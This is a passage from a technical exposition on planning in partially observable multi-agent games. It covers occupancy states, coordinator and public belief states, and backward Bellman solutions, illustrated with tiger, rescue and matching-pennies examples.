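Here C(θ_t) is the probability of the observations in θ_t if the players take the actions in θ_t, summed over the hidden states. At stage 0 the only joint history is the empty one, so σ_0 gives it probability 1.

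Oliehoek proposed replacing the partial profile with this distribution for teams. At the same conference, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues introduced the name "occupancy state" for a version that also includes the hidden state, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*. Dibangoye and colleagues published a longer account of their method in 2016. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016) extended the idea from teams to opponents in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*.

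Garrido-Merchán writes out the version with hidden states for the two rescuers, after they have received their signals but before they choose a door:

| Signals (first, second) | Victim on the left | Victim on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The last column is the occupancy state over joint histories alone. It contains as much information as the other two columns, because the belief b(s | θ_t) depends only on the model. For example, multiplying 0.34 by 0.32/0.34, the belief that the victim is on the left, recovers the entry 0.32. Wiggers and colleagues prefer the version without hidden states because it is more compact.

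The occupancy state has to be a joint distribution, rather than a separate distribution for each player, because both rescuers' signals depend on where the victim is. Each signal points left with probability 1/2, so multiplying the separate probabilities would give 0.25 for two left signals instead of 0.34.

### Updating the distribution and computing the reward

For the joint history θ_t to continue with actions a and observations z, the history itself must first occur. Player 1 must then choose a^1, player 2 must choose a^2, and chance must produce z. Multiplying these probabilities gives the next occupancy state:

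σ_{t+1}(θ_t, a, z) = σ_t(θ_t) · β^1_t(a^1 | θ^1_t) · β^2_t(a^2 | θ^2_t) · Pr(z | θ_t, a).

The last factor is the denominator of Bayes' rule in the belief update. We can write the whole update as σ_{t+1} = T(σ_t, β_t). Buffet and colleagues use the version with hidden states, which does not require a separate calculation of the belief:

σ_{t+1}(s′, (θ_t, a, z)) = β^1_t(a^1 | θ^1_t) β^2_t(a^2 | θ^2_t) Σ_s σ_t(s, θ_t) P(s′, z | s, a).

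The expected reward at stage t is an average over joint histories and actions:

r(σ_t, β_t) = Σ_{θ_t} σ_t(θ_t) Σ_a β^1_t(a^1 | θ^1_t) β^2_t(a^2 | θ^2_t) r(θ_t, a),

where r(θ_t, a) is again the expected reward given the joint history and the actions.

As an example, take the first update in the decentralised tiger problem. Suppose player 2 listens at stage 0, while player 1 listens with probability 0.9 and opens the left door with probability 0.1. If both listen, they both hear "left" with probability (0.85² + 0.15²)/2 = 0.3725. If player 1 opens the door, the noises carry no information and each of the four pairs has probability 1/4. The probability that both players listen and hear "left" is therefore 0.9 × 0.3725, or about 0.335, and the whole occupancy state at stage 1 is:

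| Player 1's history | Player 2 listened, heard left | Player 2 listened, heard right |
|---|---|---|
| listened, heard left | 0.335 | 0.115 |
| listened, heard right | 0.115 | 0.335 |
| opened left, heard left | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| opened left, heard right | 0.025 | 0.025 |

This update is deterministic, even though the game is random. In a single-player POMDP, by contrast, the next belief depends on what the player observes. A lone player who listens once for the tiger moves from a belief of 0.5 that it is on the left to a belief of either 0.85 or 0.15, depending on what they hear. The planner for two players observes nothing during the game, so it keeps both possibilities in one distribution, weighted by their probabilities. It accounts for the players' own random choices in the same way.

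### Why the occupancy state is sufficient

Suppose two different partial profiles lead to the same occupancy state σ_t, and the same decision rules β_{t:H−1} follow. The formulas for the reward and the update contain σ_t, β_t and the rules of the game, but none of the earlier decision rules. The expected reward at stage t is therefore the same in both cases, and so is σ_{t+1}. The same argument applies at stage t + 1 and at every later stage. Writing V_t(σ_t, β_{t:H−1}) for the expected discounted reward from stage t onwards, we get

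V_t(σ_t, β_{t:H−1}) = r(σ_t, β_t) + γ V_{t+1}(T(σ_t, β_t), β_{t+1:H−1}).

The proof works because the belief b(s | θ_t) does not depend on the strategies. If a player could see the hidden state without this appearing in the player's history, their actions would be evidence about the state. The strength of that evidence would depend on the player's earlier decision rules, so the occupancy state over joint histories would no longer be sufficient.

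Oliehoek proves a related result about optimal decisions in teams, and Wiggers and colleagues adapt it to zero-sum games. Both proofs use induction backwards from the last stage, where only the immediate reward remains. The induction hypothesis is that the occupancy state at stage t + 1 determines the optimal decision rules from there on. The occupancy state at stage t and the rules for that stage determine the occupancy state at stage t + 1, so the property also holds at stage t.

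### How much the occupancy state leaves out

Wiggers and colleagues present the occupancy state as a summary of many partial profiles, while Buffet and colleagues write that occupancy states and partial profiles correspond one to one. The second description is more accurate when players randomise, because histories record actions, so one can recover the decision rules from the distribution. In the tiger table, the entries for histories in which player 1 listened sum to 0.9, the probability that player 1's rule gave to listening. In general, β^1_k(a | θ^1_k) is the probability that θ^1_k occurs and action a follows, divided by the probability that θ^1_k occurs.

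Two partial profiles have the same occupancy state exactly when they differ only in their rules for private histories that never occur. A planner that writes out every joint history discards little besides those rules when it replaces a profile with its occupancy state.

Merging equivalent histories shrinks the occupancy state much more. When the planner merges two histories, it adds their probabilities. After ten rounds of listening in the tiger problem, each player's 1,024 noise sequences fall into 11 classes. Merging the sequences in each class cuts the occupancy state from about a million entries (1,024 × 1,024) to 121 (11 × 11).

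A team does not need to randomise. Players using deterministic strategies can work out their own past actions from their strategies and observations, so Oliehoek defines a second distribution, over hidden states and observation sequences without actions. It has to include the hidden state because the observations alone no longer determine the belief. Quite different decision rules can lead to the same distribution of this kind.

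In the tiger problem, two players have nine possible pairs of first actions, but these produce only two distributions. If both listen, the noises are informative, and if anyone opens a door, the tiger's position and the noises are random. Oliehoek counted the distributions in several standard test problems:

| Problem | Stage | Deterministic partial profiles | Different distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
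| Tiger | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Tiger | 2 | 729 | 20 |
| Tiger | 3 | 4.78 million | 4,520 |
| Hotel | 2 | 59,000 | 4 |
| Recycling robots | 2 | 729 | 441 |
| Firefighting | 2 | 729 | 729 |

Two partial profiles with the same distribution can earn the same expected reward from then on, so a team planner needs to keep only the one with the higher reward so far. How much this saves depends on the problem. It saves nothing in firefighting, and much less in recycling robots than in the tiger problem, even though merging histories works well for recycling robots. Merging compares two histories under one partial profile, whereas this method compares two partial profiles.

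Some games have much smaller occupancy states. Oliehoek notes that a distribution over the hidden states is enough for the teams described earlier, whose players each see and control a separate part of the state. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024) note in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* that the state itself can replace the occupancy state if both players can see the whole state.

### Matching pennies: an interval of states

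At stage 0 of the lopsided matching pennies game, there is one occupancy state, with all its weight on the empty joint history. Player 1 then picks heads with probability p. After merging the histories that differ only in player 2's irrelevant first action, two joint histories remain, and the update gives

σ_1(player 1 picked heads) = p, σ_1(player 1 picked tails) = 1 − p.

A single number, p, therefore describes the occupancy state at stage 1. If player 2 picks heads with probability q, the reward formula again gives 5pq − 2p − 2q + 1 at that stage.

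Player 1's two deterministic rules give p = 0 and p = 1. Randomised rules give every value in between, so the possible occupancy states fill the interval from 0 to 1. The equilibrium strategy leads to p = 0.4, which a planner that considered only deterministic rules would never reach.

The game and its set of joint histories are finite, but the space of occupancy states is continuous. This is because an occupancy state assigns a probability to each joint history, and these probabilities vary continuously with the players' decision rules.

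A team that uses only deterministic rules can reach a finite number of occupancy states. With two actions and two observations per player, each player has 128 plans for the first three stages. The team can therefore reach at most 128², or 16,384, occupancy states at stage 3.

### Dimension of the reachable set

With two actions and two observations, each player has 64 private histories at stage 3, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 joint histories. A probability distribution over them has 4,095 free numbers, since the probabilities must sum to 1. But the planner controls only the decision rules for stages 0, 1 and 2, which contain 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 free probabilities for each player, or 42 in total. The occupancy states that the players can reach at stage 3 therefore form a set of dimension at most 42.

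| Stage | Joint histories | Free numbers in an arbitrary distribution | Free probabilities in the partial profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 255 | 10 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 4,095 | 42 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,535 | 170 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 | 682 |

If every private history can occur, the dimension at stage 3 is exactly 42, because the occupancy state then determines all 42 probabilities. Including the hidden state adds entries to the distribution without increasing this dimension. With two hidden states, an arbitrary distribution at stage 3 would have 8,191 free numbers, but the partial profile would still have 42.

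The reachable set is also curved. Matching pennies shows this if we keep player 2's irrelevant first action. Let u be the probability that player 2 picks heads at stage 0. The four joint histories at stage 1 then have probabilities

pu, p(1 − u), (1 − p)u and (1 − p)(1 − u).

The occupancy states the players can reach form a two-dimensional surface inside the three-dimensional space of all distributions over the four histories. If both players always pick heads, all the probability is on "heads, heads", and if both always pick tails, it is all on "tails, tails". The average of these two occupancy states gives each of those histories probability 1/2. The players can't reach this average, because they would need a shared coin to vary their choices and still match every time. Merging the histories that differ only in player 2's action removes u and reduces the surface to the interval from 0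 to 1.

If player 2's decision rules stay fixed, σ_t is linear in player 1's realisation weights, because each entry of σ_t contains exactly one of those weights as a factor. In matching pennies, varying p with u fixed traces a straight line on the surface, and so does varying u with p fixed.

### A game played on occupancy states

The update and the expected reward are enough to define a new game, which Delage and colleagues call the *occupancy Markov game*. It has these parts:

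- The states are the occupancy states, starting from σ_0.
- An action of player i at stage t is a whole decision rule β^i_t.
- The next state is T(σ_t, β_t).
- The reward to player 1 is r(σ_t, β_t).
- The horizon H and the discount factor γ are the same as in the original game.

Buffet and colleagues note that mixing two actions produces nothing new, because an average of two decision rules for the same stage is itself a decision rule.

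A complete strategy profile now traces a single path σ_0, σ_1, …, σ_{H−1}, and its value is a sum along that path:

V_0(β) = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} γ^t r(σ_t, β_t).

This formula has no expectation because the occupancy states already contain all the probabilities. In matching pennies, the reward at stage 0 is zero and the sum is γ(5pq − 2p − 2q + 1), as before. Every profile has the same value in both games. Both games also have the same equilibria if a strategy in the new game is still one decision rule per stage, chosen without seeing the other player's rules.

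For a team, the same construction has a single planner, who chooses both players' decision rules. Szer and colleagues took this central view in 2005, but their planner kept the initial belief and all the earlier decision rules. Dibangoye and colleagues later replaced these with the occupancy state, which turned the team problem into a Markov decision process with continuous states and deterministic transitions. Their planner knows the players' rules but sees none of their actions or observations.

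Wiggers and colleagues describe the zero-sum version slightly differently, as a game in which the hidden state is the joint history and the only observation carries no information. A player who knows all the earlier decision rules then has σ_t as their belief about the hidden state, so both descriptions lead to the same calculations.

### No player observes the occupancy state

During play, each player sees only their own private history. To calculate the occupancy state, a player would also need to know the opponent's past decision rules, which the game does not reveal. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye stress that the occupancy state is in general neither public nor accessible to either player. It is used to calculate strategies before the game, and the resulting strategies must depend only on private histories.

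Teammates who have agreed on a profile can calculate σ_t in advance, and each can then combine it with their own private history to estimate what the other has seen. For example, a rescuer whose signal points left knows that the other's signal also points left with probability 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. σ_t is fixed once the team agrees on its profile, so knowing it gives a teammate no information about how a particular game has gone.

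An opponent has no reason to reveal their decision rules or follow an announced plan. Wiggers and colleagues nevertheless treat past decision rules as observable, on the grounds that both players are rational. Delage and colleagues object that players in a zero-sum game want to deceive each other, and develop their theory without this assumption.

In matching pennies, the assumption changes the strategies but not the value. If player 2 could see p before choosing, the best reply would be heads for p below 2/5 and tails for p above 2/5. Player 1 would still choose p = 2/5 and expect 1/5. Player 2 would then be indifferent, so a planner that recorded player 2's reply might record "always heads". That strategy is unsafe in the real game because player 2 can't see p.

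In 2025, Escudie and colleagues argued that the occupancy Markov game is not a fully faithful translation of the original game, because a planner chooses decision rules based on a state that neither player can see, so its equilibria need not match those of the original. Delage and colleagues avoid the mismatch by defining a solution of the occupancy game as an ordinary behavioural strategy, but they need extra bookkeeping to recover that strategy from the calculation.

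Escudie and colleagues instead give each player an *occupancy set*, which contains all the occupancy states consistent with that player's own decision rules. A player can calculate this set without knowing anything about the opponent's rules. In matching pennies with player 2's first action included, player 1's set is the line of points with player 1's actual p and every possible u. Player 2's set is the line with the actual u and every possible p. The two lines cross only at the true occupancy state, but neither player knows where on their own line it lies.

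## Belief states when some information is public

An occupancy state depends only on the rules and the strategies, so it stays the same however a particular game goes. In many games, though, all players see some of the events, such as the bets in poker. A planner can use these public events to rule out some joint histories. The distribution over the remaining histories plays the same role for several players as a belief about the hidden state does for one.

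### One player

A lone player can replace their history with a belief b over the hidden states, because the history contains all the evidence there is about the state and nobody else acts on information that the player lacks. Bayes' rule updates this belief just as it does for joint histories. If b′ is the new belief after action a and observation z, the best expected total from stage t onwards is

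V_t(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) r(s, a) + γ Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) V_{t+1}(b′) ].

Neither this formula nor the update mentions the history, so two histories with the same belief call for the same plan.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, illustrate this with a single-player tiger problem. The payoffs are 10 for finding the treasure, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. If the tiger is behind the left door with probability b, opening the right door has an expected payoff of 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100. At the last stage, this is better than listening only if b is above 0.9. One noise from the left gives b = 0.85, which is too low, but two give 0.97. After "left, right, left" the belief is again 0.85, so the player can treat this history like a single "left".

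### Two players and beliefs about beliefs

With a second player, the future also depends on that player's actions, which depend on a history the first player can't see. Take the two teammates who each choose heads or tails and score 1 if they match. If the first chooses heads with probability p, the second's best expected score is max(p, 1 − p). This can be anything from 1/2 to 1, even though the second player's own history is the same for every p. The value of a decision therefore depends on the strategies used before it as well as after it, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) call the backward dependence problem in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), which presents a superhuman program for the hidden-piece board game Stratego, gives the same reason why imperfect-information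 games are difficult.

If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, player 1 needs only a belief over hidden states and player 2's histories, as in a best-response calculation. Otherwise, player 1 also needs a belief about the strategy. A sensible player 2 chooses a strategy by considering what player 1 believes, which depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 believes, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build this regress into a framework called the interactive POMDP. Its states are pairs (s, m), where s is the hidden state and m is a model of the other player. A model contains the other player's history, a function from histories to action probabilities, and a description of how that player receives observations. Some models are simple, such as one of a player who picks every action with equal probability. Others describe a rational player with beliefs of their own, including beliefs about the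 first player. A belief over these pairs again summarises the player's whole history, but to update it the player must also use each model to predict what the other did, and then update that model for what the other may have observed.

In one two-player version of the tiger problem, a listener hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, even if the other player opens a door, and also hears whether a door creaks. The creak signal is right with probability 0.9, and each of the two wrong signals has probability 0.05. Suppose player 1 listens twice, hears the tiger on the left both times, and thinks player 2 opens each door with probability 0.1 at every stage. If player 1 heard no creak the second time, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If player 1 heard a creak, player 2 probably opened a door and the tiger may have moved, so the probability falls to 0.896. This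 is just below the 0.9 threshold for opening a door, so at the last stage player 1 should listen again.

Infinitely nested beliefs are only computable in the limit, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. A level-0 player treats the other player as random noise in the environment. A level-1 player has beliefs about level-0 players, a level-2 player has beliefs about players up to level 1, and so on. With M models at each level, solving the problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l single-player POMDPs.

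Unlike an equilibrium strategy, this approach is meant for responding to an opponent who is not playing an equilibrium. Its weakness is that the response depends on which models the player starts with. A level-2 player can mispredict a level-3 opponent, and adding levels only recreates the problem at a higher level, because no computable player can fully model an opponent who is modelling them in turn.

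### The coordinator

Teammates can avoid the regress by agreeing on a strategy profile in advance. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) show how such a team can plan using what all its members observe. They imagine a coordinator who sees only this public information. Good actions depend on private information, so the coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, a function from that player's private information to an action, and the player applies it.

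In their smallest example, two players see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each then chooses between two actions. A deterministic strategy fixes an action for all four combinations of bits, so there are 2^4 = 16 strategies per player and 256 pairs. The coordinator already knows the common bit, so a prescription only has to cover the two values of the private bit. This gives 2^2 = 4 prescriptions per player and 16 pairs. The coordinator solves the problem once for each value of the common bit, so it evaluates 2 × 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

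For longer games, split each private history into the part c_t that everyone knows and the part p^i_t that only player i knows. The public part can only grow, since nobody forgets it. The coordinator's belief is

Π_t(s, p^1, p^2) = Pr(s, p^1, p^2 | c_t, earlier prescriptions).

The coordinator faces a single-player POMDP. Its hidden state is (s_t, p^1_t, p^2_t), its actions are pairs of prescriptions, and its observations are the information made public at each stage. The single-player argument therefore applies, and the coordinator can choose the best prescriptions from Π_t alone.

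Every player knows c_t and the agreed plan, so each can work out the current and earlier prescriptions alone, and no one has to act as coordinator during the game. Conversely, once the public history is fixed, any team profile gives one prescription per player. Nayyar and colleagues use these two translations between plans and profiles to prove that the team and the coordinator can achieve the same values. Their result covers teammates who see each other's actions but not each other's observations, who share everything after a delay, or who report to each other at fixed intervals.

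A decision rule for stage t contains one prescription for every public history that could have occurred. A planner who works with occupancy states has to choose the whole rule at once, while the coordinator chooses only the prescription for the public history that occurred.

### The two rescuers

Garrido-Merchán's rescuers have no public information, so the coordinator has to choose prescriptions without seeing either signal. Each rescuer has four: always go left, always go right, follow the signal, or do the opposite. The 16 pairs fall into seven groups:

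| Prescriptions | Pairs | Score if splitting up costs 20 | Score if splitting up costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always the same door | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always different doors | 2 | −20 | −2 |
| One fixed door, one follows | 4 | −7 | 2 |
| One fixed door, one does the opposite | 4 | −13 | −4 |
| Both follow | 1 | −0.4 | 5.36 |
| One follows, one does the opposite | 2 | −13.6 | −1.36 |
| Both do the opposite | 1 | −12.4 | −6.64 |

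If the penalty for splitting up is c, following the signals scores 6 − 0.32c, which beats agreeing on a door as long as c is below 18.75. The signals are equally accurate whatever the value of c, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that the penalty for failing to coordinate determines whether the rescuers should use them.

Suppose the second rescuer's signal is public because it comes over a radio that both can hear. If both go to the door it indicates, they never split up and are right with probability 0.8, so they score 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, whatever the penalty for splitting up. A planner who sees both signals would score the same. The first rescuer's private signal doesn't raise the score, because it can at most cancel the public one and leave the two doors equally likely.

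The number of prescriptions grows quickly with the amount of private information. Garrido-Merchán counts 81 prescriptions per player for four private observations and three actions, which gives 6,561 pairs for two players. For three players with eight private observations and four actions each, there are about 2.8 × 10^14 combinations at a single stage.

### From occupancy states to public beliefs

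When nothing is public, c_t is empty and the coordinator's belief depends only on the earlier prescriptions, which are then complete decision rules. The belief is therefore the version of the occupancy state that includes hidden states. For the rescuers, it is the table of eight probabilities given earlier.

When some information is public, the coordinator keeps the entries of the occupancy state that fit the public history and rescales them to add up to 1. If the radio points left, four entries remain: 0.32 and 0.02 if the first signal also points left, and 0.08 and 0.08 if it points right. They add up to 0.5, so the coordinator doubles them, and the victim is on the left with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. The next belief is random because it depends on which way the radio points, whereas the occupancy state evolves deterministically.

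At the other extreme, if the players share every observation and action, they have no private information. Each prescription is then just an action, and Π_t is the belief a single player would hold about the hidden state.

### Public belief states in zero-sum games

The same idea works for opponents, except that two players choose prescriptions instead of one coordinator. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a *public state* as all the situations that an outside observer can't tell apart. In an example from *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020), two players each roll one die in the open and one in secret. The public state contains 36 outcomes, of which each player considers 6 possible because they know their own secret die.

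A *public belief state* combines the public state with probabilities for each player's private information. Brown and colleagues explain it with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card, and the referee draws an action from the probabilities announced for the player's actual card. Everyone can then update the probabilities of both cards by Bayes' rule. An announcement contains 3 × 52 = 156 numbers and the public belief state contains 104, one for each card each player might hold. The modified game has no private information, so it resembles chess, except that its positions and moves are continuous. Brown and colleagues argue that the two games are strategically identical if the players' strategies in the original game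 are common knowledge.

Garrido-Merchán gives a smaller case from Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player always checks with a jack or a queen and checks with a king two-thirds of the time. After a check, the public probabilities of the jack, queen and king are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2/3, or 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A second player who holds the queen can rule that card out, which leaves 0.6 for the jack and 0.4 for the king.

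In a zero-sum game every public belief state has a single value, which is not true of a history on its own. Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL learns these values by playing against itself and uses them to evaluate positions where its search stops. In 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it beat the professional Dong Kim by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand.

### Does announcing strategies change the game?

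As "always heads" in matching pennies showed, a good reply to an announced strategy can be unsafe when no strategy is announced. Sokota and colleagues give the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 instead of 1 if either player chose scissors. The only equilibrium is to play rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. If player 1 has to announce these probabilities, every reply earns player 2 the same, so "always paper" is part of an equilibrium of the announced game. In the real game, an opponent who expected "always paper" would play scissors and win 2 every time, which is the most that anyone can lose. Sokota and colleagues prove more generally that strategies recovered from a public-belief game can be maximally exploitable.

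Only the player who moves later can be exploited, because their reply need not hold up if the other player changes strategy. This does no harm in a team, since a teammate would not try to exploit the weakness.

Brown and colleagues knew of the problem and avoid it by making it uncertain which strategy the program is using. ReBeL's search improves both players' strategies over many iterations. During a real game, the program picks one iteration at random and acts as if both players use the strategies from that iteration. It may always play rock in one game and paper in another. This is safe as long as the average over iterations is close to an equilibrium and the opponent can't tell which iteration the program picked. Brown and colleagues prove that the average approaches an equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues object that the program must then run as many iterations in play as in training,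 and must keep the strategy it found until the end of the part of the game it searched.

Sokota and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. At every decision, each player receives a bonus of α times the entropy of their action probabilities, which measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. Any α above 0 gives every subgame exactly one equilibrium. Player 2 then has only one best reply to an announced strategy, and Sokota and colleagues prove that the strategies recovered from the announced game form the equilibrium of the original game with the same bonus.

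In lopsided matching pennies without discounting, player 2's reply to an announced probability p of heads becomes

q = 1 / (1 + exp((5p − 2)/α)).

With α = 0.1, the equilibrium is p ≈ 0.409 and q ≈ 0.393, compared with 0.4 for both without the bonus. Player 1's exploitability is about 0.017 and player 2's is about 0.015, while "always heads" has an exploitability of 1.8. Sokota and colleagues prove a general upper bound of αT|log ε|, where T is the number of moves and ε is 1 divided by the number of actions. Here the bound is 0.1 × 2 × 0.693, or about 0.14, so the actual exploitability is much smaller.

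A smaller α brings the solution closer to a true equilibrium but makes player 2's reply more sensitive to errors. With α = 0.01, player 2 should pick heads about 40% of the time. If the planner overestimates p by 0.01, the formula gives heads a probability below 1%, and player 2 becomes easy to exploit. Sokota and colleagues address this by starting with a large α and lowering it gradually. In their experiment on modified rock-paper-scissors, exploitability in the original game fell towards zero with this schedule, levelled off above zero with a fixed α, and stayed high without a bonus.

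Escudie and colleagues objected in 2025 that the recovered strategies may still be highly exploitable and that nothing guarantees an exact equilibrium. In 2026 they added that announcements give the players information they don't have in the real game. They are right that an exact equilibrium isn't guaranteed, since a fixed bonus always shifts the solution a little. But the limit on exploitability holds for any exact solution of the game with the bonus, so a highly exploitable strategy must come from a large α or an inaccurate calculation. For someone who needs a good approximation, the more serious difficulty is computing the solution accurately when α is small.

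### When little is public

Public beliefs also become unwieldy when the players have little information in common. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, study Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In two-player Texas hold'em, a public state contains at most about 1.6 million combinations of cards. In Fog of War chess, the set of histories that common knowledge doesn't rule out can have up to 10^18 members. It includes positions that look unrelated, such as two connected only by nine levels of "I think that you think".

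Their program, Obscuro, samples a few hundred of the positions that fit its own observations instead of computing this set. It leaves out any position that both players know both have ruled out. This assumes that deeper levels of knowledge rarely affect the best move, much as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. The method can discard positions that matter, so it is not always sound in theory. Obscuro nevertheless scored 85% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat the world's top-ranked human player.

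### One-sided games

Nested beliefs disappear if one player sees everything. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which player 2 knows the hidden state and player 1's past actions and observations, but not the action player 1 is about to take. Player 1's whole history is then public, so player 2 can calculate what player 1 believes. Player 2's only private information is the current state and a past that no longer affects what can happen. The public belief state therefore reduces to player 1's belief b over the hidden states.

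This belief still depends on player 2's strategy. If μ(a^2 | s) is the probability that player 2 takes action a^2 in state s, player 1's new belief after action a^1 and observation z is proportional to

Σ_s Σ_{a^2} b(s) μ(a^2 | s) P(s′, z | s, a^1, a^2).

*Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) includes an example from computer security in which each attack on a network succeeds with probability 0.2. Suppose the defender is certain that the network is clean and then receives no useful observation. The defender should now believe that the network is compromised with probability 0.2 if the attacker always attacks, or 0.1 if the attacker attacks half the time.

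Defenders rarely know how much an attacker has found out. A defender who assumes that the attacker knows everything gets a strategy whose guarantee also holds against attackers who know less, though the strategy may be more cautious than necessary. Horák and colleagues solved games of this kind with up to 4,500 states. They also added a procedure for choosing actions during play that guarantees player 1 nearly the value of the game.

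The beliefs still form a continuum. Hammar and Alpcan replace this continuum with a finite set of representative beliefs and assign every other belief to the nearest one. If the true value varies by at most e among beliefs assigned to the same representative, the error is at most e/(1 − γ). Their method was up to 79% faster than heuristic search and handled larger games, but a regular grid grows quickly with the number of hidden states. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, it has 66 points for three hidden states and 92,378 for ten.

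The kinds of state differ in what they condition on and in when they are enough:

| State | What it conditions on | When it suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Belief over hidden states | The player's own history | There is one player |
| Interactive belief | The player's own history and a starting belief over models of the other player | The other player fits one of the models |
| Coordinator's belief | The public history and earlier prescriptions | The players are a team |
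| Occupancy state | The partial strategy profile | Always for calculating values, but opponents need further steps to find safe strategies |
| Public belief state | The public history and both players' strategies | For values in zero-sum games, while safe strategies need randomised search or a change to the rewards |
| One-sided belief | The less informed player's history and the other player's strategy | For values in zero-sum games where the other player sees everything |

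## Solving from the last stage backwards

When the players share little or no public information, a planner can still work backwards through occupancy states. It begins with the last stage, where only the immediate reward matters, and uses the result to solve the stage before it, and so on back to the first. Against an opponent, this gives the correct value of the game, but it doesn't automatically give safe strategies, because a decision rule that is optimal for the remaining stages can do badly in the game as a whole.

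### The subgame at an occupancy state

Suppose the decision rules before stage t have produced the occupancy state σ_t. The *subgame* at σ_t is the rest of the game from stage t onwards. It is like a new game in which chance draws a joint history from σ_t, tells each player their own part of it, and lets them play the remaining stages. Its value is

V_t\*(σ_t) = max_{β^1_{t:H−1}} min_{β^2_{t:H−1}} V_t(σ_t, β^1_{t:H−1}, β^2_{t:H−1}).

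This definition is only useful if the minimum and maximum can be swapped, as they can for the whole game. As in the whole game, the obstacle is that the payoff may not be linear in a behavioural strategy that covers several stages. Delage and colleagues address this by extending Kuhn's equivalence to subgames. They consider mixed strategies for the entire game, starting at stage 0, but only those *compatible* with σ_t, meaning that play before stage t produces σ_t.

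Buffet and colleagues had already described these strategies in detail. A compatible strategy starts from any mixture of plans for the stages before t that leads to σ_t, and divides each plan's weight among its possible continuations in any way that preserves the total. For example, if the walker on the number line goes up or down with probability 0.5 each at the first step, the plans "up, up" and "up, down" can have weights 0.5 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.3, but the weights must add up to 0.5.

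The average of two compatible strategies has the same totals, so it is compatible too. The payoff is linear in the weights, so von Neumann's theorem applies. The result also holds for behavioural strategies, by the extended equivalence. Neither player has to know σ_t for the result to hold.

### The Bellman equation

The value of a subgame depends on the values of the subgames one stage later. Set V_H\* = 0. For every earlier stage,

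V_t\*(σ) = max_{β^1_t} min_{β^2_t} [ r(σ, β_t) + γ V_{t+1}\*(T(σ, β_t)) ],

where β_t = (β^1_t, β^2_t) and T(σ, β_t) is the next occupancy state. This is the Bellman equation for the game.

The equation may look suspicious, because its right-hand side seems to let both players see the decision rules for stage t before they choose the later ones. In the real game they can't see them. The proof shows that this makes no difference to the value:

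1. Replace V_{t+1}\* with its definition. The order of choices is now player 1's rule for stage t, player 2's rule for stage t, player 1's later rules and player 2's later rules.
2. Swap the players' later rules, since the subgame at stage t + 1 has a value. Player 2's two choices are now next to each other and form a single choice of all the remaining rules.
3. Swap this choice with player 1's later rules. This is possible because the game still has a value if player 1 has to use a particular rule at stage t.
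4. Combine player 1's two choices. The formula is now the definition of V_t\*(σ).

### Matching pennies, backwards

In the lopsided matching pennies game, the occupancy state at stage 1 is the probability p that player 1 picked heads. Only player 2's action still matters. Heads gives player 1 an expected 3p − 1 and tails gives 1 − 2p, so with γ = 1 the value of the subgame is

V_1\*(p) = min(3p − 1, 1 − 2p).

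| p | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails | V_1\*(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The graph of V_1\* is a tent with its peak at p = 0.4. At stage 0 there is no immediate reward, so player 1 chooses the p with the highest V_1\*(p). The value of the game is 0.2, as before.

Treating each backward step as a matrix game gives the wrong answer here. The planner would write down the value for each pair of deterministic decision rules and let the players randomise over the rows and columns. But picking heads for certain leads to p = 1, and picking tails for certain leads to p = 0. Both are worth −1, so every entry in the matrix is −1, and so is the value of the matrix game.

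The matrix is built as if player 2 knew whether p = 0 or p = 1. When player 1 randomises, the occupancy state lies between the two, and player 2 has to choose without knowing the side of the coin. Buffet and colleagues call this kind of one-stage problem an "abnormal-form game".

### Concave for one player and convex for the other

The tent is an example of a general property that Wiggers and colleagues proved in 2016. To state it, we split the occupancy state into two parts. Player 1's *marginal*, σ^{m,1}, gives the probability of each of player 1's private histories. Player 1's *conditional*, σ^{c,1}, gives the probability of each of player 2's histories given player 1's history. Their product is the occupancy state.

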